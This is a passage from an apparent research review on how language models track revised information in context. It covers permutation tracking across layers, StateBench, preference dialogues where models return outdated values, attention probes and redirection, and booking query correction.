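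If the user later writes "put the projector back for Tuesday", a model may keep leaving the projector out even though the user has restored it. This is the reverse of the usual concern, which is that a model will keep using something the user has withdrawn. Code Llama made this mistake in most of the peach texts, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever did. Llama 3.1 70B was more likely to make an error when the user withdrew one of two identical items than when the user restored an item.

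A longer gap between the two messages may not help. In Code Llama, the signal at the box number faded as instructions accumulated, but the signal at the object word, which causes the suppression, stayed about equally strong. However, Tang and colleagues tested short descriptions of boxes, not conversations, and in their example the peach returned to a different box. The percentages therefore don't reliably show how often a chat assistant would omit the projector. Asking the assistant to write out both lists after such a change would make the omission easy to notice.

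### The number of layers

Transformers can learn to compute a changing state across their layers if their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 permutations. Each permutation rearranged three or five objects, and the model had to give the arrangement after every step.

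The models did not go through the steps one by one. Many of them combined neighbouring permutations into larger and larger groups, which works because the grouping makes no difference to the result:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Here $a_t$ is the permutation at step $t$, and the order runs from left to right. In the idealised version of this method, the activation at position $t$ after layer $l$ contains the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations:

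$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

One layer covers two steps, two layers cover four and three cover eight, so 100 steps need seven layers. The probe results were consistent with this, since deeper layers contained the correct arrangement for exponentially longer sequences. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then used grouping for the rest. These models usually generalized less well to sequences longer than those in their training.

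Tang and colleagues found nothing comparable in the boxes task. They suggest that the results differ because the instructions in their task name every object they affect. In the example at the start of this section, the last instruction that mentions the key gives its location, so the model can find the key without following the earlier steps. A permutation, by contrast, specifies only how to rearrange whatever is there. Training probably matters too, because Li and colleagues rewarded their models for giving the correct state after every step, whereas ordinary text seldom describes the whole situation after each change.

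*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a version of the boxes task that removes this shortcut. Its "move" instructions don't name the objects, so what each one moves depends on what earlier instructions put in the box. Each text also has up to 32 instructions instead of 12. The chains of dependent steps are therefore much longer, which makes the task harder for a standard transformer.

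Long chains are a problem in theory because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next word. With the grouping method, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can track permutations of five or more objects through chains of every length, provided that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which theorists believe but haven't proved. For three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle, because the model can get the answer by counting. Li and colleagues found no models that did the whole computation this way, so the theory is more useful for identifying a transformer's limits than for predicting what it will learn.

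Written reasoning relaxes the limit. When a model writes "Box 1 now contains the lamp and the ring", those words become part of its context, and it can start the next step from them. Each word it writes also passes through all the layers again, so the number of steps it can perform grows with the length of its reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also shortens the stretch of text over which the model has to preserve the fading information about each box.

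Current models still have trouble with very long chains of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents StateBench, a test with 8 to 64,000 changes that distinguishes four kinds of update.

| Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | x is 4 |
| Overwrite a value | x is 4, and later x is 2 |
| Change a value relative to itself | Add 5 to x |
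| Copy or swap values | Exchange x and y |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on values set once and on plain overwrites. Their accuracy on relative changes and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Like relative changes and swaps, the updates in Guo and colleagues' parcel logs depend on earlier updates.

The same study trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Transformers learned the plain overwrites at these lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer sequences. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a state from one token to the next, solved the first three kinds of update even with 64,000 changes. Neither design fully mastered swaps, although Gated DeltaNet learned them at the training lengths and transformers did not.

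"Make that Thursday" is an overwrite, "a day later than we said" is a relative change, and "switch Anna's slot with Ben's" is a swap. People rarely make more than a few such changes in one conversation, so current models should seldom face sequences of changes as long as those they failed on in StateBench.

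## Changed preferences: why the old value is returned

Models also make mistakes when they don't have to combine several statements. For example, a user might ask for vegan recipes and later switch to Mediterranean ones, and the model might still answer "vegan" when asked for the current preference. To find out why, Guo and colleagues used an overwrite test with short lists of numbers and Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), a separate set of tests that includes dialogues about preferences, planning decisions and the long logs of parcels and software files. For the simpler tests, they also examined the models' activations, which requires open weights. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024.

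### Old values as the main error

In the overwrite test, the model reads 20, 40 or 80 lines that assign numbers to named variables. One variable receives two, four or eight old values before its current one, which the model has to report. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 333 of 900 prompts, and in 331 of those it gave an old value of the right variable. The lists also contained numbers for other variables, which the model could have given instead.

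Qwen's accuracy fell from 82% with two old values to 62% with four and 45% with eight. As a control, Guo and colleagues gave the variable a different name in each of the earlier lines. The numbers stayed in place, but only one line now concerned the variable in the question, and Qwen answered every prompt correctly. Longer lists also reduced accuracy when they contained old values. With eight old values, accuracy was 51% in lists of 20 lines and 38% in lists of 80.

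The main part of CICM consists of 1,200 dialogues about a user's favourite music genre, meal style or way of learning. The user states a preference, revises it between one and six times, changes some other preferences and talks about unrelated matters. In the last message, the user names one preference and asks for its current value. GPT-4.1 wrote the text, but a program chose the values and their order, so the correct answer is always known.

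Qwen gave the current value in 471 dialogues, an old value in 589, a value of another preference in 76 and something else in 64. Its accuracy was 47% with one old value and 32% with six. Accuracy was surprisingly low even after a single revision, largely because of a sentence that appears in half of the dialogues.

### Mentioning the old value again

Shortly before the question in those dialogues, the user says that they are "still thinking about" the most recent old value when they compare options. Qwen answered 12% of these dialogues correctly, compared with 66% of the dialogues without that sentence. A person might also take the sentence to mean that the user is going back to the old preference, so Guo and colleagues tested other versions of it on the same 600 dialogues.

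| Late message about the old value | Qwen2.5-7B: current value | Qwen2.5-7B: old value | GPT-4o: current value | GPT-4o: old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is "still thinking about" it | 12.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 19.0% |
| It was an earlier choice and is no longer current | 62.5% | 25.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text that doesn't mention it | 62.3% | 17.0% | 95.0% | 2.8% |

The ambiguous wording thus caused most of the drop, and clear revisions fail less often than the original dialogues suggest. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the errors, though, since Qwen still gave an old value a quarter of the time after the user had explicitly called it outdated.

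Clarifying the question helped less reliably than clarifying the late mention of the old choice. Guo and colleagues asked for the most recent explicit update and added that later mentions of earlier choices don't count as updates. When the late mention was ambiguous, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 89% but lowered Qwen's from 12% to 7%. When the late mention was clear, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 62.5% to 39%. One possible reason for Qwen's lower accuracy is that the phrase "earlier choices" makes the model attend more to those choices.

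Qwen also returns the old value more often when the mention is closer to the question. In 600 pairs of dialogues, the same sentence calling the old value outdated appeared 20 to 32 messages before the question in one version and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. Moving the sentence closer raised the share of old-value answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o never gave an old value, and its accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 96.5%.

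Results were more mixed in dialogues from six domains, including meeting rooms and delivery points. In versions that newer models wrote in more varied language, moving the outdated mention closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 22% to 28%, while Llama's stayed at about 3% to 4%. GPT-4o answered all 720 questions in this part of CICM correctly. Repeating an old value near the question is therefore risky with some small models, but not a general cause of failure.

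### Open answers and multiple choice

CICM takes its preferences from PrefEval, a benchmark from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025). PrefEval tests whether a model applies a user's preference without being told to. For example, a user says that they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where many of the usual recommendations involve jazz. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a question, and up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the two.

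Models from 2024 often failed to follow a preference stated earlier in the conversation. When ten turns of other conversation separated the preference from a question about restaurants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each respected it 7% of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview did so 50% of the time. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised these figures to 45%, 91% and 98% respectively. The reminder worked better than asking models to criticise their own answers or showing them examples of step-by-step reasoning. In many cases, then, the models could find the preference but didn't use it without a reminder.

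Zhao and colleagues also inserted a conflicting preference earlier in the conversation. Surprisingly, models followed the later preference better than when it was the only one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stating more preferences makes a model pay more attention to all of them. This is compatible with the CICM results because the questions differ. A PrefEval question doesn't name the preference, so the main risk is that the model overlooks it, and a second statement on the same topic makes that less likely. A CICM question names the preference, so the model mainly has to choose between the preference's old and new values.

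PrefEval has an open version, where the model writes recommendations, and a multiple-choice version with four options. Scores on the two correlated at 0.73, so Zhao and colleagues propose the multiple-choice version as a cheaper substitute. It may be adequate for measuring accuracy, but it can give a misleading picture of the errors.

The evidence for this comes from *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that test whether models can disregard some information in a conversation while keeping the rest. The models did well when there was nothing to disregard and much worse when there was. Models that remembered more in the first case weren't better at ignoring information in the second.

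Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 783 of the benchmark's questions about changing preferences, once with open answers and once with multiple choice. Its accuracy was similar, at 69.3% with open answers and 70.9% with multiple choice, but old values made up 82% of the errors in open answers and only 29% in multiple choice. The list of options probably leads the model to wrong answers that it would rarely write unprompted. The 82% is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o classified most of the open answers. If 20 of its labels were wrong, the true share could be from 74% to 90%, which is still far above 29%. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would estimate Qwen's error rate on open answers well but would probably underestimate how many of those errors are old values.

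### Reading the current value from the activations

A model that answers with an old value may have lost the current one, or it may still have it and fail to use it. To distinguish these cases, Guo and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of CICM's 21 preference values was current. The probe uses the last-layer activations at the position where the answer begins, and they tested it only on dialogues not used in training.

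When the models answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen and 82% for Llama. After adjusting for length, these probabilities were about seven percentage points lower than for correct answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 3% and 6%. Both models therefore still held the current value in most cases when they gave an old one.

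The probe learns its own way of reading the activations, which may differ from the output layer's. Guo and colleagues tested whether strengthening the pattern the probe had found would change the answer. On questions the models had got wrong, they added the pattern for the correct value to the last layer. The strongest change raised the share of current-value answers in Qwen by 36 points more than a random change of the same size did. In Llama, the difference was 71 points. Adding the pattern to a middle layer had almost no effect. The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose the pattern, so the result shows that they could control the output, but not how the models normally choose an answer.

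### From attention to the answer

A model gets a value largely by attending to the place where the user stated it. When Dokme and Heck blocked attention to that place in eight models, accuracy fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. The next step is to test whether models attend to the wrong statement when they give an old value.

When Qwen wrongly returned an old value, the share of its attention on statements of old values was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues call this shift *attention drift*. *SinkTrack* (2026) uses the term differently, for attention that moves toward the most recent words as a model writes. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there may be no shift. Llama also returned old values, so either this measure misses the relevant attention heads or the errors have another cause.

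In Qwen, the attention and the answer could also be correlated because some other fault caused both. Guo and colleagues therefore paired 120 failed prompts from the overwrite test with successful versions, in which they had renamed the variable in the earlier lines. They copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. For each copy, they measured how much it closed the gap between the two runs in the model's preference for the current value over the old one.

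| Component copied from the successful run | Average share of the difference restored |
|---|---|
| All activations at a position, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| All activations at a position, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |
| Query at the answer position | 11.2% |

Replacing the old values' keys had a large effect. A key determines how well a position matches a query, and the copied keys came from lines about other variables, so it makes sense that the old values stopped competing with the current one. This shows that the values compete at least partly in the matching step. The negative figure for the current value's key is harder to interpret. In the successful version, the current value's line is the only one about its variable, so its key may lack information that marks it as the latest of several.

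Pythia-160M is small enough to examine head by head. Replacing the outputs of 12 of its 144 attention heads restored 81% of what replacing all of them did. In one of these 12 heads, the current value received 75% of the attention before correct answers and 40% before old-value errors. What the head would pass on from the current value hardly changed, so it could still copy the right word but attended too little to that word's position. Removing a few heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% for random sets of heads.

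Pythia's errors often developed after the revision. Guo and colleagues cut conversations off at different points and asked the same question each time. In 39 of 121 failures, Pythia already favoured the old value straight after the revision. In the other 82, it favoured the old value only after later text, which included another mention of that value. Replacing the current value's key prevented 93% of the test failures when the question came immediately, but only 9% when it came after the rest of the conversation. In Pythia, unlike in Qwen and Llama, the current value also became much harder to read, with the probe's average probability for it falling from 81% to 35%.

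In all five models that passed the checks for this comparison, a conflicting revision moved attention toward the old value, even when the final answer was right. A model can therefore answer correctly despite some attention drift. Whether it does depends on how large a lead the current value has and how many old values it competes with.

### How several old values outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues use a model with a single attention layer to explain why more old values cause more errors. They assume that attention picks one statement of the preference, with a probability equal to its attention weight, and that the model then copies the value in that statement. Let $s_c$ be the attention score of the current value and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ the scores of $k$ old values. Considering only these statements, the probability of a correct answer is

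$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

If the current value's score exceeds every old value's score by the same lead $\Delta$, this becomes

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+k}$$

With a lead of 1, the current value's share is $e/(e+k)$.

| Lead $\Delta$ | One old value | Four old values | Sixteen old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 15% |
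| 2 | 88% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 56% |

In every cell of the table, the current value gets more attention than any single old value. With a lead of 1, it gets 2.7 times as much, but four old values together get more than it does. The current value itself is unchanged, so a probe could still find it. To keep its share at 73% with $k$ old values, the lead would have to be $1+\ln k$, which is about 3.8 for sixteen old values.

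For example, in the Pythia head whose attention to the current value fell to 40%, the strongest old value had only a slight advantage on the failed prompts, with odds of about 1.3 to 1, but the old values together received 60% of the attention.

The formula also fits the overwrite test fairly well. A constant lead of 2 would give accuracies of 79%, 65% and 48% with two, four and eight old values, compared with Qwen's 82%, 62% and 45%. This is weak evidence, though, because the lead was chosen to match those three results. The formula also implies that the odds of a correct answer halve each time the number of old values doubles. If accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of that number, the middle of the curve is nearly straight, like the decline that Wang and Sun measured, although the need to list 46 answers probably caused part of that decline.

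One might expect a model to give the latest statement a large lead simply because it is the closest to the question. However, many models, including Qwen and Llama, encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on where they are in the text. If two statements are otherwise alike, their scores differ only through their distance $d$ from the question:

$$s(d)=\sum_b w_b\cos(d\,\theta_b+\psi_b)$$

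Each term is a wave with its own strength $w_b$, frequency $\theta_b$ and starting point $\psi_b$, so the score can rise as well as fall with distance. For example, a single wave of strength 1 might repeat every ten positions and peak at distance zero. If the current value is at distance 1 and the old one at distance 5, their scores are 0.81 and −1, and the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. Adding five words before the question moves them to distances 6 and 10. The scores become −0.81 and 1, and the odds favour the old value by about 6 to 1, even though the two statements are still in the same order.

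A real attention head combines many waves, and training can teach a model to prefer later statements at the distances it usually encounters. The example shows only that the design doesn't guarantee this preference. The one-layer model also leaves out the effects of other layers. When Guo and colleagues predicted actual answers by adding a score for matching the right preference to a score for recency, they got only 43% of Qwen's answers and 40% of Llama's right. The formula explains well how a model can return an old value while the current one remains available, but it can't reliably predict individual answers.

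### Which old value comes back

If all old values had equal scores, each would be equally likely to replace the current one. In the overwrite test, models returned the most recent old value much more often than that. It accounted for all 54 of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors with two old values, 81% with four and 44% with eight, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% by chance. With 64 old values, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o also tended to return the most recent one, although they made only 34 such errors between them. None of these models returned the first value.

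Chattaraj and Raj concluded the opposite, that early values interfere with later ones. They report that with three values per item, the wrong values came on average from near the start of the sequence, and 14% were the very first value. These two results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same answers, since an item with three values has only two old ones. As the number of values grew, the average position of the wrong values moved to the middle of the sequence, where it would also be if models picked old values at random.

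Their stronger evidence is that models recall first values better than latest ones when asked for each, and Qiao and colleagues found the same with a single item. But a value that is easy to recall on request isn't necessarily the one a model gives by mistake. Qiao and colleagues also measured attention, activation similarity and output scores for each candidate value. When models made errors, all three measures were more even across the candidates, with none clearly ahead. This looks more like the near-equal scores in the one-layer model than a strong bias toward the first value.

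The error patterns in Wang and Sun may reconcile much of this. With few updates, mistaken answers were values from just before the current one. With more updates they spread to much earlier values, and with the most updates a substantial share were the very first values. The falling percentages in the overwrite test fit the start of this progression. The tests also differ in format, since Wang and Sun, like Chattaraj and Raj, asked for 46 values at once. For an ordinary conversation with a few revisions, the best guess is that a mistaken assistant will return the value the user has just replaced, especially if the user has mentioned that value again. In the preference dialogues with two or more old values, the repeated value made up at least 94.5% of old-value answers from both Qwen and Llama.

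### Redirecting attention

If a model returns old values because they receive too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this in selected attention heads at the last position before the answer. They added a bias $\beta$ to the current value's attention scores and subtracted it from those of the old values. This raises the logarithm of the ratio of current to old attention weights by $2\beta$.

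In the adaptive version, the bias depends on how far the ratio is from a target. For four of the five models, the target was $e^4$, or about 55 to 1 in favour of the current value. If the current value had a lead of 1 over four old values, the ratio would start at $e/4$, or 0.68 to 1, and the bias would be about 2.2. If the ratio already meets the target, the method changes nothing. Two other models received a fixed bias.

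For comparison, the experimenters left the attention unchanged and inserted a message stating the current value just before the question. They tested each model on 960 preference dialogues that they had not used to choose the heads and settings.

| Model | Bias | No help | Redirected attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Adaptive | 28% | 93% | 69% |
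| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | Adaptive | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Adaptive | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 41% | 42% | 99% |

With the adaptive bias, the models kept at least 98% of the answers that were originally right. Applying the method to random heads or random words produced no comparable gains, and reversing its direction made answers worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved even though its errors showed no clear attention drift, so attention can control Llama's answer even if misplaced attention isn't what usually causes its errors.

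Redirection worked better than the reminder in both Llama models and Gemma, while the reminder worked better in all the Qwen models and Mistral. Redirection had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-14B, where it corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors. The fixed bias may explain this, but the heads and settings also differed, so we can't tell from the table whether redirection becomes less effective in larger models.

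Both methods depend on a parser, a program that uses the dialogues' fixed sentence patterns to find the current and old values. The parser could therefore answer the question by itself. The experiment is useful for testing the explanation, but it doesn't yet provide a fix for real conversations, where users phrase revisions in many ways. The test dialogues also used the same preferences and sentence patterns as the dialogues used to choose the heads. If a developer had a reliable way to find the current value, a reminder would be easier to use than either method because it needs no access to the model's attention. The reminder in PrefEval is easier still because it is only an instruction to consider what the user said, though it doesn't specify which of two conflicting statements is current.

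### Decisions and long logs in recent models

More recent models do well at applying revised requirements to a decision. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios in which a model books a venue, catering and transport or schedules sessions in meeting rooms. The history contains 24 or 96 instructions for several projects. Some set defaults for everyone, some override them for one project, and some withdraw an earlier instruction. The model has to work out which requirements still apply and find the best option that meets them.

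GPT-5 gave the best option in 92 of 96 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 88. The remaining cases were answers in an invalid format, answers cut off by the output limit or technical failures. Every readable decision from the full history was correct, so there is no sign of old-value errors here. However, the 72 instructions added to make the longer histories all concerned other projects, so this test doesn't show what happens when one project's requirements change dozens of times.

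The logs of 2,048 operations were much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Each operation moves items around a cycle of two to four slots. It counts only if the log marks it as committed and part of production, so the model also has to skip tests and cancelled moves.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but this is weak evidence of an old-value error because the items move so often among only 16 slots that nearly every item must have been there at some point. In the written reasoning of its completed answers, Opus started from the slot in question and traced the item backwards. In one failure, it got the 210 most recent moves right, then misread a single cycle and followed the wrong item back to the start of the log. This kind of error is a slip in a very long calculation, whereas the smaller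 models only had to compare statements and chose the wrong one.

Two further results support this reading. Opus answered 16 of 17 questions correctly on logs of 1,024 lines, where the chains to trace were shorter, averaging 92 operations. It answered 12 of 17 in a version where some moves took effect only when a later line confirmed them, though the sample is too small to show that the delay caused the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four trial logs when given only the full history, but succeeded on all four when the log included a correct list of the slots' contents 512 operations before the end.

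## Changed booking details in travel dialogues

Booking conversations are a less direct test than the preference tests, because the assistant has to search a database with exactly the details the user still wants, rather than say which price range is current. A search can go wrong because the model uses an old value, but also because it forgets a detail or adds one the user never mentioned.

Most research on changed booking details uses two collections of dialogues. MultiWOZ covers travel services such as hotels, restaurants and trains, and SGD (Schema-Guided Dialogue) covers 45 services of many kinds. Developers originally used both to train and test systems that recorded what the user wanted in a table, a task called dialogue state tracking.

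### Early tests with corrected requests

Chen and Huang made 8,001 test dialogues from MultiWOZ. In each one, they copied a user message, changed one value in the copy (for example, "college" to "park"), and inserted the copy right after the original as a correction. They left the rest of the conversation unchanged and put a question about the value at the end.

When the user stated only the new request, a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024 or before gave the corrected value in 73% of dialogues, and a GPT-4 version from the same period did so in 67%. These figures use the majority answer over five runs. They rose to 80% and 76% when the user also rejected the old value. The difference was larger for short corrections such as "In fact, park", after which GPT-3.5 was right only 51% of the time, compared with 77% when the user also named the mistake. The wording may not explain the whole improvement,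 because the dialogues in which the user rejected the old value also included an assistant reply confirming the update.

Chen and Huang suspect that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because its training against malicious prompts made it resist changes, but they did not test this. Their method may also have made the task harder than a real conversation. The later messages came from a dialogue in which the user still wanted a college, so they could contain hints of that original request. When the experimenters swapped the two requests, so that the original one came last, GPT-3.5 followed the later request 85% of the time. The format also made a difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored 73% on the corrections without a rejection when it received the whole dialogue in one message and 60% when it received the dialogue turn by turn.

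### From the user's words to a query

Dokme and Heck removed the final question and had models write the database query themselves. Their study appeared in September 2026, but the eight open models it tested are from 2024 and early 2025. The models, which have 7 to 72 billion parameters, are a smaller and a larger version of each of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant, adds that it should be in the centre, and later says "on second thought, make it moderate". The model reads up to 64 lines of the dialogue and should then write this:

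> domain: restaurant; area: centre; pricerange: moderate

A program runs the query, and the model uses up to three of the results to write its reply.

Just before the model writes the query, probes can detect fairly well which details the user has specified, in this case an area and a price range but no cuisine. Their F1 scores, which missed details and false alarms both lower, were between 0.75 and 0.81. The probes were much worse at identifying the values. On 3,255 test cases, they identified the value 96% to 99% of the time at the words where the user stated it, but only 18% to 31% of the time just before the query, three turns later.

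Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a probe placed on the word "moderate" only has to recognise that word. When Dokme and Heck added the name of the detail to the query, as in "pricerange:", the probes' accuracy at the new position rose to between 62% and 94%. The models therefore seem to retrieve most values only when they are about to write them, much as the models in the boxes task gathered a box's contents after the question had named the box. In Qwen2.5-7B, this worked well for details with few possible values, such as price ranges, and badly for names and times.

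After a revision, probes can still recover both values at the points where the user stated them. In 304 revisions from SGD, they identified the old value 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the query, however, probes barely distinguished the current value from the old one, scoring 48% to 58% on SGD and 51% to 59% on dialogues constructed for the experiment. More complex probes did no better.

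Some of the models did much better than the probes. The constructed dialogues came in pairs that contained the same two values and differed only in which one was current. Llama 3.1 70B chose the current value in both dialogues for 72% of the pairs, while Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 3%. The larger models must therefore work out the current value in some way that these probes miss, or work it out later. Guo and colleagues' probes found the current value in most cases, but they read the activations after a question had named the preference, which may explain the difference.

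### Hiding a mention before and after its replacement

Dokme and Heck wrote 214 pairs of dialogues to test whether a replaced value still affects the model. The dialogues in each pair are identical up to the last user message. In both, the user asks for a cheap restaurant and later says "make it moderate instead". One ends with the user confirming the change, and the other with the user telling the assistant to ignore it and keep the first price range. The word "cheap" is in the same place in both, but it is the replaced value in the first and the current one in the second.

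The experimenters then blocked attention to "cheap" and measured the change in the model's preference:

$$z=\log P(\text{cheap})-\log P(\text{moderate})$$

Averaged over the eight models, hiding the word "cheap" lowered $z$ by 14.66 when it was current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. The odds fell by a factor of about two million in the first case and about 550 in the second. Hiding random words of the same length had almost no effect.

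Some drop is expected in both versions because the user says "cheap" only once, but the drop is smaller after the replacement, which means that the models rely less on the word once it is out of date. How much less varies a lot between models. In Qwen2.5-72B the drop shrank from 20.67 to 4.57, but in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral it shrank only from 9.02 to 6.28.

These shifts also affected which value the models chose. After adjusting for the effect of hiding random words, hiding "cheap" lowered the models' accuracy by 58 percentage points more when it was the current value than when it was the old one. The difference was 86 points for Qwen2.5-7B and only 5 for the smaller OLMo.

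The advantage of the new mention is short-lived. Dokme and Heck also hid the original mention of either the old value or the new one at different points after a revision, then subtracted the effect of hiding the old mention from the effect of hiding the new one. A positive number in the table means the model relied more on the new mention.

| Model | At the revision | One turn later | Four turns later |
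|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.3 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 9.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8.4 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 8.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Within four turns, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and both OLMo models relied more on the old mention of a booking detail than on the new one. For the other four models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

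The old mention still influences the models after the revision. Hiding it four turns later shifted the preference by 4.7 to 11.6, depending on the model. This does not show that the models go back to the old value. The experimenters hid only the original mentions, and later messages may repeat the new value, for instance when the assistant confirms it. A model that can read "moderate" in the confirmation loses little when the original mention is hidden. The later measurements also cover fewer conversations, 334 at four turns compared with 727 at the revision.

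### Forgotten details and old values

Dokme and Heck let the models handle bookings with a simulated user and examined each detail missing from a query to see where the process of append, select and deploy fails.

A probe estimated the probability that the model represented the detail as one the user had specified. A second test measured whether the model, when given the name of the detail, ranked the current value above its strongest competitor. Qwen2.5-7B left out 687 details in 2,379 queries.

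| Kind of failure | Probe's estimate | Preferred value | Missing details | Repaired by supplying the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail not represented | 30% or less | Any | 230 | 48% |
| Wrong value chosen | 70% or more | A competitor | 38 | 13% |
| Right value not used | 70% or more | The current one | 197 | 93% |
| Ambiguous | In between, or no clear preference | Any | 222 | 55% |

The last column comes from a test in which the experimenters added only the name of the missing detail and let the model fill in the value. This fixed nearly all cases in which the model had the right value but had not used it. The result is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had sorted the cases partly by what the model preferred once it had the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the name fixed only 49% of such cases.

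The account also fits the three kinds of failure unevenly. Choosing the wrong value is a failure to select, and not using the right one is a failure to deploy, but in the largest group of unambiguous cases, the model showed little sign of treating the detail as relevant. Almost a third of the cases were ambiguous, and this share ranged from 24% to 47% across the seven models with complete results. Unused values made up 55% of the omissions in OLMo 2 7B and 11% in Mistral 7B. The account helps separate possible causes, but it doesn't yet establish which is most common. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, found a similar gap between tracking requirements and following them. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B to list current and withdrawn requirements, which it did correctly in 92% of turns, but it still followed withdrawn ones more than twice as often as before the training.

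Using the old value was a small part of the problem. In a larger run of 6,000 simulated bookings per model, Dokme and Heck looked at revisions where both the old and current values were still in the visible conversation. Qwen2.5-7B used only the old value in 29 of 753 cases (4%) and only the current one in 692. Llama 3.1 8B used only the old value in 121 of 884 cases (14%) and only the current one in 702. Four other models each made fewer than ten such errors in 3,000 bookings. Qwen2.5-7B returned old values far more often in Guo and colleagues' preference dialogues, which often repeated the old value shortly before the question.

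When the models made old-value errors, the old mention was often the cause. Hiding it corrected 17 of Qwen's 29 errors and 47 of Llama's 121, while hiding random text corrected 3 and 8. Hiding the old mention rarely introduced new errors, turning 2 of Qwen's 692 correct decisions and 9 of Llama's 702 into wrong ones. An assistant can't use this method on its own, though, because someone has to tell it which mention is out of date.

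### A controller that edits the query

Dokme and Heck also built a program, the *State–Action Controller*, that corrects the query before it reaches the database. It uses the probes to determine whether a detail belongs in the query, which they detect well, and takes the values from the conversation text.

If the probe's estimate for a detail missing from the query is above 70%, the controller proposes adding it with the latest value the user stated. If the estimate for a detail already in the query is below 50%, the controller proposes deleting it, unless the user's words still support it. It replaces a value only when the user later stated a different one in a sentence with a typical phrase for changing one's mind. Finally, it checks that the database accepts the result. These steps take 5 to 7 milliseconds, while the two models timed took around a second to write a query.

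The main test ran five of the models with 1,000 simulated users each. For comparison, the experimenters also had the same models list all of the user's requirements before each search, and trained a small separate model, T5, to do the same.

| Source of the query | Exactly right queries | Successful bookings | Correct queries left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% |
| Model lists requirements first | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50.3% |
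| Same, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
| Separate T5 tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% |
| Built from the true requirements | 98.3% | 42.3% | n/a |

With the controller, the share of exactly right queries rose by 30 percentage points, but the share of successful bookings rose by only 10. Much of this difference arises because even nearly perfect queries would have raised success only to 42.3% (last row). The controller therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain that better queries could bring in this setup.

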